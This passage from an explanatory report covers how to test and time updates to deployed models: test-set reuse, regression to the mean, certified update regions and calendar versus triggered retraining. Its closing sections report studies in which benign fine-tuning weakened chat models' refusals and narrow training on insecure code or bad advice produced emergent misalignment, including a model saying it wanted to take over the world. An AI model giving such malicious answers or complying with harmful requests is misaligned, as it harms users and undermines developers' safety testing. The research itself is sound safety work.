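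The problem gets worse when developers use the results to design the next model. Even if they never see the test cases, they learn something from each score about which changes suit those cases. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), a team that included several FDA staff, simulated a developer who exploited this. The first model was already the best possible, so all 50 proposed changes were bad. The developer learned only whether each change had passed a test on the same 100 cases, and kept making changes in any direction that had passed. With no correction for repeated testing, at least one bad change passed in 75% of the simulations. By the end, the model's ROC-AUC had risen by at least 0.02 according to the tests, but had actually fallen by 0.025 on average.

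The corrected methods in the study kept this error rate at the intended 10%. They do this by counting every comparison the developer could have made. If each test returns only yes or no, the developer's next model can depend only on the answers so far, and the possible histories form a tree. Fifteen tests allow $2^{15} - 1 = 32{,}767$ possible comparisons, although the developer will make only 15 of them. The simplest correction divides the 10% allowance equally among all 32,767, which leaves about 0.0003% for each.

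That is safe but wasteful. Feng and colleagues improved on it in several steps, which they compared in a simulation where most of the proposed changes were good:

| Method | Updates approved out of 15 tests, on average |
|---|---|
| Equal division of the allowance | 2 |
| Also passing on the share of each approved update to later tests | 4.5 |
| Also allowing for the similarity between successive models | 5 |
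| Using a pre-specified update procedure | 5.5 |

In the last method, the developer writes down beforehand exactly how it would update the model if it ignored the test results. The actual updates usually resemble these hypothetical ones. The more closely they do, the less the developer can have learned from the test set, and the smaller the correction needs to be. A developer who followed the plan exactly would need to correct for about 15 comparisons instead of 32,767. Final models under this method had an average ROC-AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.75 under equal division. Most of that improvement probably came from the better accounting, since the written plan raised the number of approvals only from 5 to 5.5.

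Overfitting a test set does not always make a model worse. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had a language model suggest up to eight changes to a land-cover classifier in each of 200 rounds, and reused the same 2,000 test cases throughout. Under the simplest rule, which accepted the best-scoring change, 19% of the accepted updates brought no real improvement. Under a stricter method that revealed only which change, if any, had been accepted, every accepted update was a real improvement. Yet the final classifiers were equally good, about seven points better than the original. In this experiment, careless reuse mainly damaged the evidence, because the developer could not tell which updates had helped.

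Experience with public benchmarks is also fairly reassuring. When researchers built new test sets for the image benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, accuracy fell by 3–15% and 11–14% respectively. According to *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026), this was largely because the new images differed from the old ones, not because of overfitting from years of reuse. One explanation for the limited overfitting is that researchers react mainly to clear new records, so most scores don't influence later models.

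*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that this protection weakens when a test reports several measures, because a model can then be the best in many different ways. The test set has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of submissions if the number of measures is fixed, but with the square root if there are enough measures. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 doubles the logarithm but multiplies the square root by ten. In deliberate attacks on four language-model benchmarks, models that came first on the reused questions failed to come first on held-out ones 95% of the time when the attacker saw results by task, and 49% of the time when the attacker saw only new overall records.

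Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into this problem. But it matters for safety testing because safety tests usually have several measures. The hiring vendor, for example, checks agreement with experts and the shortlisting rates of men and women, and might add the rate for older applicants. A vendor that tunes its model against all these measures on one test set has more ways to fit that set by accident.

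### Fixes made after an alarm

Reactive updates have a further problem, because the alarm that prompts them can go off by chance. Suppose the bank's fraud model misses 10% of frauds, and the bank learns the outcome of 100 frauds each week. The number missed will vary by about three from week to week by chance. If the bank sets the alarm to go off at 16 or more missed frauds, it will go off about twice a year even if nothing changes, and in those weeks the model will have missed 17 frauds on average.

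The engineers fine-tune the model. Even if this has no effect, they should expect about 10 missed frauds the next week, so the fix will seem to have cut missed fraud by 40%. A harmful fix that raised the true rate to 13% would probably look like a success too. This is *regression to the mean*, in which an extreme result is usually followed by one closer to the average. A trigger on a noisy measure picks out unlucky weeks, just as choosing the best of 50 candidates picks out a lucky model.

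The bank can avoid the mistake by running the old model alongside the new one on payments that arrive after the alarm. If both miss 10% of the fraud, the alarm was noise or the problem went away by itself. If the old model still misses 17% and the new one misses 10%, the fix worked. Before-and-after figures that start from the week of the alarm would look the same in both cases.

Testing the fix on the incident that prompted it has a different weakness. If the engineers fine-tune on 300 examples of the new fraud and the model then catches 295 of them, the result shows little more than that training worked. Holding back 100 of the examples for testing would show whether the model recognises new cases of the same fraud. But neither test includes ordinary payments, so neither can show whether the fix makes the model wrongly block more of them. If the bank handles a million payments a day and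 the share wrongly blocked rises from 0.1% to 0.3%, the bank will refuse another 2,000 legitimate payments a day.

### What a clean run of tests rules out

After an urgent fix, a team may have time for only a few hundred tests and see no failures. Suppose the developer in the poison-control example gives its patched chatbot 200 dangerous requests and the model refuses them all. If the true failure rate were $p$, the chance of $n$ independent tests without a failure would be $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

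$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a model passes all 200 tests, the developer can rule out failure rates above 1.5% with 95% confidence. The true rate could still be 1%, at which the model would answer 10,000 of every million requests it should refuse. Ruling out rates above 0.1% takes 3,000 tests without a failure, and ruling out rates above one in a million takes three million. A single failure in 200 tests raises the upper bound from 1.5% to about 2.4%.

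This rule is useful for reactive updates because it makes no assumptions about how or why the developer changed the model. It does assume that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Two hundred rewordings of the same question provide much less evidence than 200 different questions. Attackers also look for requests that work instead of sending typical ones, so a low average failure rate is weak evidence of how hard the model is to break.

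As with the bleeding detector's pass mark, repeated attempts undermine the bound. If engineers make ten versions that each fail 1.5% of the time and test each on 200 new requests, there is a 40% chance that at least one version will have no failures in its test. If they use the same 200 requests every time and correct each failure they see, a clean result is almost guaranteed, so it provides very little evidence of safety.

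### Updates with a proof attached

All these methods check a model after training. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) instead calculates in advance how far the parameters can move before a chosen property might fail. Any update within those limits keeps the property, regardless of the data or training method used.

For example, suppose a small model scores each payment for fraud as $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, with weights $w_1 = 0.4$ and $w_2 = 0.5$, and flags payments that score above 1. A known fraud with inputs $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 2$ scores 1.4. If each weight can move by at most $r$, the lowest possible score is $1.4 - 3r$, so the model will still flag this fraud as long as $r$ is less than about 0.13.

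Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues do this for neural networks with many parameters and examples. They give each parameter a lower and an upper limit, which together form a box around the current model. Their software passes these limits through the network layer by layer to find the worst output that any model in the box could give for each example. It then searches for a large box in which even the worst case meets a set standard, such as 90% accuracy on the original task. When engineers later train the model, the software moves any parameter that leaves the box back to the nearest limit.

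The result also needs a correction for the finite number of examples. With 1,000 held-out examples and 95% confidence, the standard formula for accuracy subtracts about four points, so a worst-case accuracy of 90% on the examples would support a claim of 86% for the population they came from. Reuse is a problem here too, so examples that helped to choose the box should not also serve as evidence for it.

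The team tested the method on a small network for recognizing handwritten digits, the last part of a larger image network, and classifiers for hate speech and review sentiment. The text classifiers used commercial language models, but the team froze those models and certified only one simple layer on top. In many of these tests, the updated models did about as well as models updated with ordinary methods for preventing forgetting, and also had a guaranteed minimum accuracy on the original task.

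This is still far from certifying an update to a whole chatbot. The calculated limits become looser as a network gets deeper and wider, because the method assumes the worst case at every layer, and this can leave the early layers of a deep network with almost no room to change. A guarantee also covers only a property that is measurable on examples, and accuracy at recognising hate speech is much easier to define than safe behaviour in every conversation.

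The box may also exclude the fix the engineers need. In one digit-reading experiment, a model confined to the basic box reached only 20% accuracy on its second task. When the researchers shaped the box using a small sample of data from that task, accuracy rose to 73%, though it varied widely between runs. Their best result without such a sample was 39%. Knowing roughly what kind of update will come therefore helps a great deal, even though the proof does not require it.

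Related methods have similar limits. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applies the idea to programs that learn by trial and error. Engineers list the forbidden actions in each situation, and every later version within the certified region avoids them. The team tested this only in simple grid worlds. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) describes a way for a developer to prove to an outsider that an update stayed within declared limits, without revealing the parameters. It worked on GPT-2, an early language model, and checking the proof took about ten milliseconds. A regulator could use something like this to enforce a limit on the size of an update. But the proof covers only how much the parameters changed, and a small change can still make a large difference to behaviour.

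### What has to be fixed in advance

These guarantees apply whether or not an update was scheduled, and most do not require anyone to know its content beforehand. However, the developer must set the rules of the test first.

| Guarantee | What the developer needs before the update | Does it cover an unplanned fix? |
|---|---|---|
| Few bad approvals over time | A margin, an error allowance and all earlier approved versions for comparison | Yes, if the population stays the same |
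| A limit on the chance of ever deploying a bad version | A schedule for spending the allowance and a source of new test data | Yes |
| Valid reuse of a test set | A limit on what developers learn from each test | Yes, but a written update procedure lets more good updates pass |
| The $3/n$ bound | A number of tests and a source of cases | Yes, if nobody used those cases to make the fix |
| A certified region | A measurable property and a calculated region | Yes, if the fix fits inside the region |

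A bank that has not prepared for emergency fixes cannot test one properly on the night of an attack. It would have to choose its pass marks after seeing the model's scores, probably on cases that the engineers had already used. Before any attack, the bank could write a procedure and set pass marks for such fixes, set aside several thousand ordinary payments that nobody uses for development, and reserve part of its error allowance for emergencies. The test of an overnight fix would then be as sound as the test of a monthly retrain, although the bank would have to replace the reserved payments once engineers had used the results to revise a model.

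## Experiments on timing: retraining by calendar or by trigger

Careful tests can show whether a bank's new fraud model is good enough to release, but not when to train one. Researchers study timing by replaying the same data several times through the same kind of model, changing only the rule that decides when to retrain. Retraining on a fixed schedule beat every trigger in some experiments and did worst in others, largely because the experiments differed in how many retrains they allowed and how heavily they penalized each one.

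### Equal budgets

Dasari tested retraining rules in 3,933 simulated runs, each of which fed a model a stream of examples one at a time. The artificial streams contained 10,000 examples, and the relation between inputs and correct answers changed halfway through. In some streams it changed abruptly, in others it changed over 1,000 examples, and in others it switched back and forth every 1,000 examples. Dasari also built streams of 50,000 examples from real records of network traffic and consumer loans, and added the same patterns of drift.

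Each rule could retrain at most 5, 10 or 20 times per stream. In the main runs, a new model took effect 11, 105 or 520 examples after retraining began, and no other retrain could start in the meantime. Dasari compared four rules:

- **Calendar** spaces its retrains evenly, for example every 500 examples with a budget of 20.
- **Error threshold** retrains when the model gets more than 27% of the last 200 examples wrong.
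- **Drift detector** retrains when a statistical test called ADWIN finds a change in the error rate.
- **No retraining** keeps the first model throughout.

The table gives accuracy after the drift on the artificial streams, for models that stayed frozen between retrains.

| Rule | Abrupt drift | Gradual drift | Recurring drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
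| Drift detector | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| No retraining | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

Before rounding, calendar retraining beat the threshold trigger by 8.6 points under abrupt drift and 9.8 under gradual drift. It beat the detector trigger by 9.0 and 16.0 points. All four differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Both triggers beat the calendar under recurring drift, but the threshold's 4.1-point lead was not significant after the correction (p = 0.14). Recurring drift switched the pattern every 1,000 examples, and a trigger tends to fire soon after each switch, whereas a calendar can match the switches only by luck.

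Retraining on a calendar also did best on the real data. Under abrupt drift in the network traffic, it reached 88.4%, compared with 78.0% for the threshold and 61.8% for the detector. On the loan data, it led under every type of drift, and its results varied about a third as much as the threshold's. But Dasari had only three versions of each real stream, so the size of these gaps is uncertain.

### Why the triggers did badly

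The threshold's main fault was that it triggered retraining too early. With the shortest of the three delays, it used up its whole budget, an average of 11.7 retrains, before the drift. The model's accuracy after an abrupt drift was then 49.3%, about the same as with no retraining.

The choice of threshold may be part of the problem. Dasari set it at 27% because the error rate before the drift averaged 23.8%, but that average seems to come from models that also learned from every example. Frozen models may always have had a higher error rate. Even the models retrained by calendar had an error rate of about 30% after an abrupt drift, so a 27% threshold could have kept triggering retraining when there was no new drift.

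Surprisingly, longer delays helped. With a delay of 520 examples, the threshold's accuracy under abrupt drift rose to 71.7%, slightly above the calendar's average of 70.3%. Each retrain in progress blocked the next one, which left about four retrains for after the drift. Much of the calendar's advantage under abrupt drift therefore seems to have come from spacing out the retrains, which a trigger could also do if it had a limit on how often it could fire.

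The detector had the opposite fault. ADWIN splits a window of recent results into an older and a newer part and raises an alarm if their error rates differ by more than chance should allow. In its original form, the difference has to exceed

$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2m}\ln\frac{4n}{\delta}}, \qquad m = \frac{n_0 n_1}{n_0 + n_1}$$

where the two parts contain $n_0$ and $n_1$ examples, $n$ is their total and $\delta$ sets the tolerance for false alarms. Dasari used a window of 500 and $\delta = 0.002$. If the split is in the middle, $m$ is 125 and $\epsilon$ is about 0.235, so the error rate has to rise by more than 23 points from one half of the window to the other. An abrupt drift that makes a model no better than chance only just does that, and in some of the streams the detector missed it. During a gradual drift, both halves contain a mixture of old and new patterns and differ by much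 less. The detector used only 30% of its budget on those streams.

When Dasari tried ADWIN on public card transactions, of which 3.5% were fraudulent, it failed in the opposite way, with false alarms using up the whole budget in 51 of 54 trial settings. Dasari attributes the false alarms to the rarity of fraud, which makes the measured error rate fluctuate.

Delays can also affect retraining by calendar. With a budget of 20, retrains are scheduled every 500 examples, but at the longest of the three delays each one takes 520. Each retrain then blocks the next, so only about ten happen. A bank that retrains monthly but needs five weeks to train, test and approve a model would have the same problem, unless it let the work on two models overlap. In these experiments, the blocked retrains lowered accuracy by less than one point for abrupt and gradual drift and by 4.9 points for recurring drift.

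### Models that learn from every example

In the other half of the study, the deployed model also adjusted its parameters slightly after every example. It had already adapted by the time any rule started a full retrain, so the choice of rule hardly mattered. On the artificial streams, accuracy after the drift was 77.1% with calendar retraining, 77.2% with either trigger and 77.4% with no retraining. Dasari had decided in advance that a difference would matter in practice if it was above two points and large relative to the variation between streams. None of the 54 comparisons met that standard, compared with 44 of 54 for frozen models.

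Full retraining sometimes made results slightly worse. On the loan data, the model scored 70.2% when retrained on a calendar schedule and 71.5% when never retrained, because each retraining discarded what the model had learned and started again from a small set of recent examples.

Few banks could copy this, because Dasari's model was a simple linear one that was given the correct answer immediately after each prediction, while a bank may wait weeks to find out whether a payment was fraudulent.

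### Putting a price on each retrain

A budget limits the number of retrains but makes each one free until the budget runs out. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, removed the limit and charged for each retrain instead. A rule's score was roughly

$$U = \text{correct predictions} - \rho \times \text{retrains}$$

where $\rho$ is the cost of one retrain divided by the cost of one wrong prediction. If a retrain costs a bank £20,000 and an average mistake costs £200, $\rho$ is 100.

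The team used 13 streams, eight of them real, and each correct answer arrived 800 examples late. The calendar rule was to retrain every 2,700 examples, and the trigger was again ADWIN. The table gives average ranks among the six rules in the main comparison, where 1 is best.

| Cost of a retrain ($\rho$) | Calendar | Drift detector | No retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.77 | 2.15 | 4.46 |
| 100 | 2.92 | 2.69 | 3.77 |
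| 200 | 4.00 | 3.15 | 3.54 |

Scheduled retraining ranked first when the cost of retraining was low and below no retraining when it was high. But the difference between scheduled and detector-triggered retraining was never statistically significant. At the lowest cost in the table, scheduled retraining did better on seven streams and detector-triggered retraining on six. One of those six was a stream of poker hands with no real drift, on which the schedule led to 379 unnecessary retrainings and the detector never fired.

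When drift recurred, whether a calendar or a trigger worked better depended on the stream. On a real stream from insect sensors, in which old patterns return, 54% of predictions were right with calendar retraining and 49% with retraining triggered by a detector. On an artificial stream that reversed every 2,253 examples, the detector method was slightly more accurate. A likely reason is that calendar retraining works for returning patterns if it is frequent enough, and an interval of 2,700 examples was too long for the second stream.

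Sadeghian and colleagues also tested a trial period for new models. Each new model handled 20% of the traffic at first and then all of it, while the software kept scoring the old model for comparison. Unless the new model proved better, the old one returned to service. Adding this trial to the ADWIN trigger lowered the score on 11 of the 13 streams when $\rho$ was 1. On a stream of forest data, it led to 57 rollbacks per run and lowered accuracy by about three points, because many of the rejected models would have been improvements.

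This is evidence against one particular trial, judged only on accuracy. Accuracy counts every error equally, so a rare but disastrous model barely lowers it. Still, the team had expected rollback to help most when a rule retrained a model on corrupted data, but retraining without a trial did better on the stream built to show this.

### Forecasting whether a retrain will pay

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, make the strongest case for adaptive timing. Their method records how accurate each past model was in each later period. It fits a simple regression to those records and uses it to forecast the accuracy of the current model and of models nobody has trained yet. In each period it estimates the total cost of retraining now and of keeping the old model, makes a cautious allowance for errors in the forecast, and chooses the cheaper option.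 The total cost is

$$C = \alpha R + \sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t$$

where $R$ is the number of retrains, $e_t$ is the error rate in period $t$ and $\alpha$ is the price of a retrain. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, a retrain costs as much as getting 10% of one period's predictions wrong.

The team tested the method on seven datasets, including electricity prices, flight delays, fake reviews and wildlife photographs. It had the lowest cost on six and the second lowest on the flight data. Its average cost over a range of prices was 2% to 19% lower than that of a calendar whose interval the researchers had chosen using earlier data. The table shows the electricity results at two prices and includes, for comparison, a rule that had access to future data.

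| Rule | Retrains ($\alpha = 0.1$) | Accuracy | Cost | Retrains ($\alpha = 0.9$) | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 2.5 | 75% | 2.24 | 0.1 | 68% | 2.69 |
| Calendar | 1.0 | 69% | 2.54 | 1.0 | 69% | 3.34 |
| ADWIN, strict setting | 1.0 | 70% | 2.47 | 1.0 | 70% | 3.27 |
| Perfect foresight | 5.6 | 83% | 1.93 | 0 | 66% | 2.68 |

Judging from the figures, each test covered about eight periods. With the high retraining penalty, a retrain at the start would have to raise accuracy by more than 11 points in every period to offset the penalty. The forecasting method almost never retrained, while the calendar method and ADWIN still retrained once each.

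At the low price, the calendar retrained too rarely. The rule with perfect foresight retrained 5.6 times and reached 83% accuracy. If retraining in all eight periods had been at least as accurate, it would have cost about 2.16, less than the forecasting method. The forecasting method therefore beat the calendar that the researchers' procedure chose, but it might not have beaten the best possible calendar.

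This explains much of the conflict with Dasari. A calendar has an advantage when every rule gets the same small budget of retrains, because it never wastes them all at once. But when a rule can choose how many times to retrain, adapting to the cost of retraining matters more, and a fixed interval is a disadvantage unless someone sets it well.

### Comparisons with an unusually frequent calendar

Mishra and Stamp (2025), in *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware*, found that retraining by trigger was about as accurate as retraining by calendar. They took samples from five families of malicious Android software, sorted each family by date, divided it into batches of 50, and trained models to tell one family from another. They compared retraining at every batch (the calendar) with retraining only when successive batches formed noticeably different clusters (the trigger). On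 average, using the trigger reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point and required about 40% fewer models. For the Boxer family, it required 35 models instead of 69.

Retraining by trigger had little chance of outperforming retraining by calendar in this comparison, because the calendar method used half of every batch for training and the other half for testing. The more useful result is that the trigger method trained 40% fewer models, but a calendar that skipped two batches in every five would have done the same. Without a comparison against such a calendar, it is hard to know how much the trigger's timing helped.

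A follow-up, *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026), has the same gap. It reports 400 experiments with three detectors, four types of model and 20 pairs of malware families. Retraining triggered by each detector came close to the accuracy of calendar retraining and needed fewer retrains. The team adjusted the models' settings on the test data because there were too few samples to set some aside, and it describes the resulting accuracy as an upper limit. It did this under every retraining rule, so the comparison between rules is more trustworthy than the accuracy figures.

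Valli V and Ji (2026), in *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining*, did compare their agent with a matched calendar, one that made nearly the same number of updates. The agent is a *contextual bandit*, a program that learns from rewards which action suits which situation. For every batch of 200 flights, it either waited or fine-tuned a model that predicts late arrivals. They measured performance with F1, which combines the share of late flights the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. The agent scored 0.207 with about nine updates, compared with 0.172 for a calendar that updated every ten batches and 0.155 for an error-prone threshold rule. It also beat the matched calendar, which updated every 64 batches.

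That is the right comparison, but the underlying model was very weak. Under every rule that updated it, its *balanced accuracy*, the average of its accuracy on late flights and on punctual ones, was close to the 50% expected from guessing. About 17.5% of the flights were late, so a program that predicted a delay for every flight would have an F1 of about 0.30, well above the agent's. The agent may have found better moments to update, but the experiment provides little evidence about timing for a model that works.

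The results depended heavily on the measure used to reward the agent. An agent rewarded for F1 made 8 updates on average and scored 0.229, while one rewarded for plain accuracy made 169 and scored 0.181. Most flights arrive on time, so a model can gain accuracy by getting better at recognising punctual flights while missing more late ones.

### The quality of the trigger

Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues compared retraining when a detector raised an alarm with retraining on a fixed schedule. They used three sets of records from data centres, where models predict which disks or computing jobs will fail. The detectors use only input data, so they can raise an alarm before anyone knows whether the predictions were right. Retraining with the best detector for each dataset used less energy than scheduled retraining, by about 40% on Alibaba's records and 7–10% on the other two. Running the detectors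 took under 4% of the total energy.

The best detector differed between the two companies' records. One that compared all input features worked best on Google's, but on Alibaba's it never fired and left the model at least 4% worse than the others. One that looked only at the most important features worked best on Alibaba's, but on Google's it fired so often that it used more energy than daily retraining. An operator would have learned which to use only after running both for some time. Valli V and Ji likewise found that a threshold set for flight data didn't work reliably on electricity data without new tuning.

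Dasari expects late labels to hurt triggers that rely on error rates more than they hurt calendars, but didn't test this. Sadeghian and colleagues found that the detector performed similarly to the calendar when labels arrived 800 examples late, but they didn't vary the delay for either rule. Valli V and Ji varied the delay for their agent and found little effect, but their model was hardly better than guessing. Late labels plausibly favour a calendar, but these experiments leave that mostly untested.

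After a correct alarm, the operator must still decide how much new data to collect before retraining. *When to Retrain after Drift* (2026) compares waiting for a fixed number of examples with an adaptive method that estimates from the data when there are enough. On motion-capture data, waiting for 128 examples gave a simple neural network a lower average error than waiting for 2,048 (9.9 against 11.0). For a model built from many decision trees, the longer wait gave a much lower error (10.6 against 16.2). The adaptive method had a lower error than either fixed wait for both models. A bank that fine-tunes overnight on a few hundred examples could therefore be retraining at the right time for one kind of model and far too early for another.

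### A calendar with triggered extras

Dasari suggests retraining on a regular schedule, with extra retrains when a trigger fires, but leaves this for future work. None of the other studies tested this combination either.

Combining scheduled and triggered retraining can limit the harm from an unreliable detector. Suppose the bank has a budget of 16 retrains a year. It could schedule one a month and keep four in reserve for alarms. If the detector missed a new fraud, the bank would still retrain within a month, and if the detector fired at random, it could waste no more than four retrains. The extra retrains could also use the same script and pass marks as the monthly ones.

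The reserve needs its own rule, or four false alarms in January could use it up. In two of the comparison rules in *RCCDA* (2025), a study of updating under limited resources, the allowance for retraining builds up at a steady rate, and a trigger can fire only when enough has accumulated. The bank could do the same by adding one extra retrain to the reserve each quarter. It would also have to decide whether an extra retrain on the 20th of the month replaces the scheduled one on the 1st.

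A fair test would compare this hybrid with a calendar of 16 evenly spaced retrains, since a comparison with 12 would favour the hybrid simply because it retrained more often. The nearest thing to evidence so far is the accidental result in which long delays kept the error threshold from triggering too many retrains, and the threshold did about as well as the calendar. That result suggests that limiting triggers would help, but not that the hybrid would beat a calendar with the same number of retrains.

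### Small models and one kind of outcome

Most of these experiments used linear models, decision trees or small neural networks. The largest models were the image networks that Regol and colleagues used for wildlife photographs, with a simple layer added on top. None involved fine-tuning a language model. A chatbot's operator might not have an error rate to compare with a threshold, because users rarely report whether an answer was unsafe. The operator would have to hire people or use another model to grade a sample of conversations, and the trigger would be only as reliable as those grades.

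The studies nearly always measured accuracy or a similar score, sometimes with a penalty for retraining or energy use. Two fraud models can be equally accurate yet wrongly block quite different customers. Valli V and Ji recorded fairness measures but did not use them to choose between retraining rules. No study checked whether retraining changed what a model would refuse to do, or made it worse at tasks outside the test.

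The number of updates also matters for safety, since each new version needs testing and adds another chance that a bad model will pass. In the malware study, retraining by calendar produced almost twice as many Boxer models as retraining by trigger, but improved accuracy by well under one point with most model types. A gain that small might not justify the extra work if a hospital had to validate every version. The retraining cost in Regol and colleagues' formula could include both validation work and the risk of releasing a bad model, but they did not estimate either.

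## Experiments on side effects: what fine-tuning changes besides its target

Researchers who study when to retrain mostly score a model on the task they retrained it for. An update can pass that test and still change how the model behaves on other tasks. *SoK* (2025), a review of security problems in AI that writes code, fine-tuned two families of models on text that contained no code. Afterwards, the models' programs worked as well as before or better but had more security holes, which a developer who checked only whether the programs ran would have missed.

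### Why a narrow update can have wide effects

A model uses the same parameters for many different inputs. Suppose a simple fraud model adds one weight to a payment's score if the payment is made abroad and another if it comes from a new device. The new fraud has both features. When engineers train the model on a fraud that it scored too low, each step changes the weights by $\eta e x$, where $x$ lists the payment's features as ones and zeros, $e$ is the error and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The score of any other payment $x'$ then changes by

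$$\Delta f(x') = \eta e \,(x \cdot x')$$

where $x \cdot x'$ counts the features the two payments share. If $\eta e$ is 0.3, the fraud's score rises by 0.6. The score of an honest tourist who pays abroad from an old phone rises by 0.3, although the engineers never trained on a tourist. In a language model with billions of parameters, the same thing happens between examples whose connection nobody can see.

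*Forgetting* is the loss of an ability a model had before an update. If the new training data contain no old examples, nothing corrects the model when its performance on them gets worse.

A model can also learn a more general trait than its trainers intended. A thousand examples of bad advice about car repair fit the rules "give bad advice about cars" and "be a malicious adviser" equally well, so the training data cannot determine which one the model learns.

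### Harmless data and weaker refusals

In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data could make it refuse fewer harmful requests. They suggested forgetting as one possible cause but did not test it. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation using 138 fine-tuned versions of eight open models.

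For most versions, the team trained a small set of added parameters on 1,600 examples from one of five public datasets. Three datasets contained general or coding instructions with helpful answers, and two contained maths problems or medical questions. The team then gave each version 288 harmful requests, and another language model judged whether the version had complied. The table shows the share of these requests that four of the models complied with. The ranges cover several datasets and three runs on each.

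| Model | Before fine-tuning | After instruction data | After maths or medical data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 34–59% | 0.3–1.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 23–34% | 1.4–3.8% |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 46–92% | 22–28% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 13–22% | 0.3–1.0% |

The type of data did not always predict the result. Training on maths problems raised compliance by 23 to 35 points in another model, OLMo-2-13B. Cao and colleagues found that training on the same maths dataset left Llama-3.1-8B's refusals intact, but *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety in that model after training on it. Differences in training settings or tests may explain the conflict, but a developer cannot assume that maths data are safe.

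Results also varied by chance. Three runs with the same model and data but different random seeds typically ended about 5 points apart, and in one case 26. A developer who approves a procedure for repeated use after testing one run could therefore get a noticeably less safe model from the next run.

Refusals also began to weaken early in training. In the runs where they ended up much weaker, compliance typically rose by 22 points, 9 of them within the first 25 of 200 training steps. By then the model had seen only 200 examples, fewer than the 300 scans in the bleeding detector's weekend fix.

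To test for forgetting, Cao and colleagues trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activations, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones in each original model. They then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. Using activations from the end of the user's request, the probe separated the two kinds as well as before in every version, even one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. Using activations from just before the answer, the separation shrank to a median of 38% of its original size in versions with weakened refusals, compared with 87% in the others.

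The models therefore seem to have kept the distinction between harmful and harmless requests but acted on it less. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) takes a different approach but similarly argues that harmless fine-tuning disrupts the mechanism that turns safety-relevant information into a refusal. A probe can't prove this, because it shows that information is present, not that the model uses it. The separation at the end of the request also fell, to 84%, on requests from sources the probe had not seen. Nobody has yet shown that a developer can use the surviving distinction to restore refusals.

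### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for code, paired with answers that contained security holes and did not mention them. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as saying that it wanted to take over the world. The researchers called this effect *emergent misalignment*. Models trained on secure code did not show it.

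Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the result in GPT-4o but noted that the rate of misaligned answers depended on the questions. It was 20% on eight questions that the original team had picked afterwards for their interesting results, and 6% on 48 questions that the team had chosen in advance.

A developer would not knowingly train on insecure code, but mistakes can get into any dataset, especially one that people assemble overnight. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found that training on wrong advice about health, law or car maintenance had the same effect as training on insecure code. They also trained on sets of 6,000 answers, some correct and some incorrect. With health advice, 25% incorrect answers were enough to make the model mildly misaligned, while with code it took 75%.

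Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code and found consistent misalignment in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. The count may be low partly because the training data was code. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) used a model with only 7 billion parameters. The model gave misaligned answers to 4% of general questions after training on insecure code, but to 20–26% after training on bad medical, legal or security advice.

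To find out why narrow fine-tuning can make a model misaligned, Wang and colleagues broke down GPT-4o's internal activity into about two million features and looked for those that became more active after fine-tuning. One of them, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, normally responds to text such as quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in fine-tuned versions. This supports the idea that narrow training can amplify a whole character that the model had already learned in pre-training.

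Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models and traced them to web documents about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers with the same content did, so the form of the data matters as well as the subject. Other researchers put more weight on the intent the data imply or on the training process. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, consider the question open because each account rests on different models and data.

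Wang and colleagues tried to repair the model that had learned from insecure code by training it on about 120 examples of secure code. Its misalignment score fell to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice instead lowered the score to 0.5%, but a model repaired this way was more likely to keep writing insecure code. On a broader set of tests, some bad behaviours had not returned to their original level even after longer training.

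In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on risky financial advice and then on safe advice, which seemed to repair it within 40 examples. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the team matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared. The model had apparently reacted in part to the style of the new data. This does not refute the GPT-4o result, which came from a different model and different data, but it means that a repair needs testing on more than the questions that first exposed the problem.

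### Answers that a new version gets wrong

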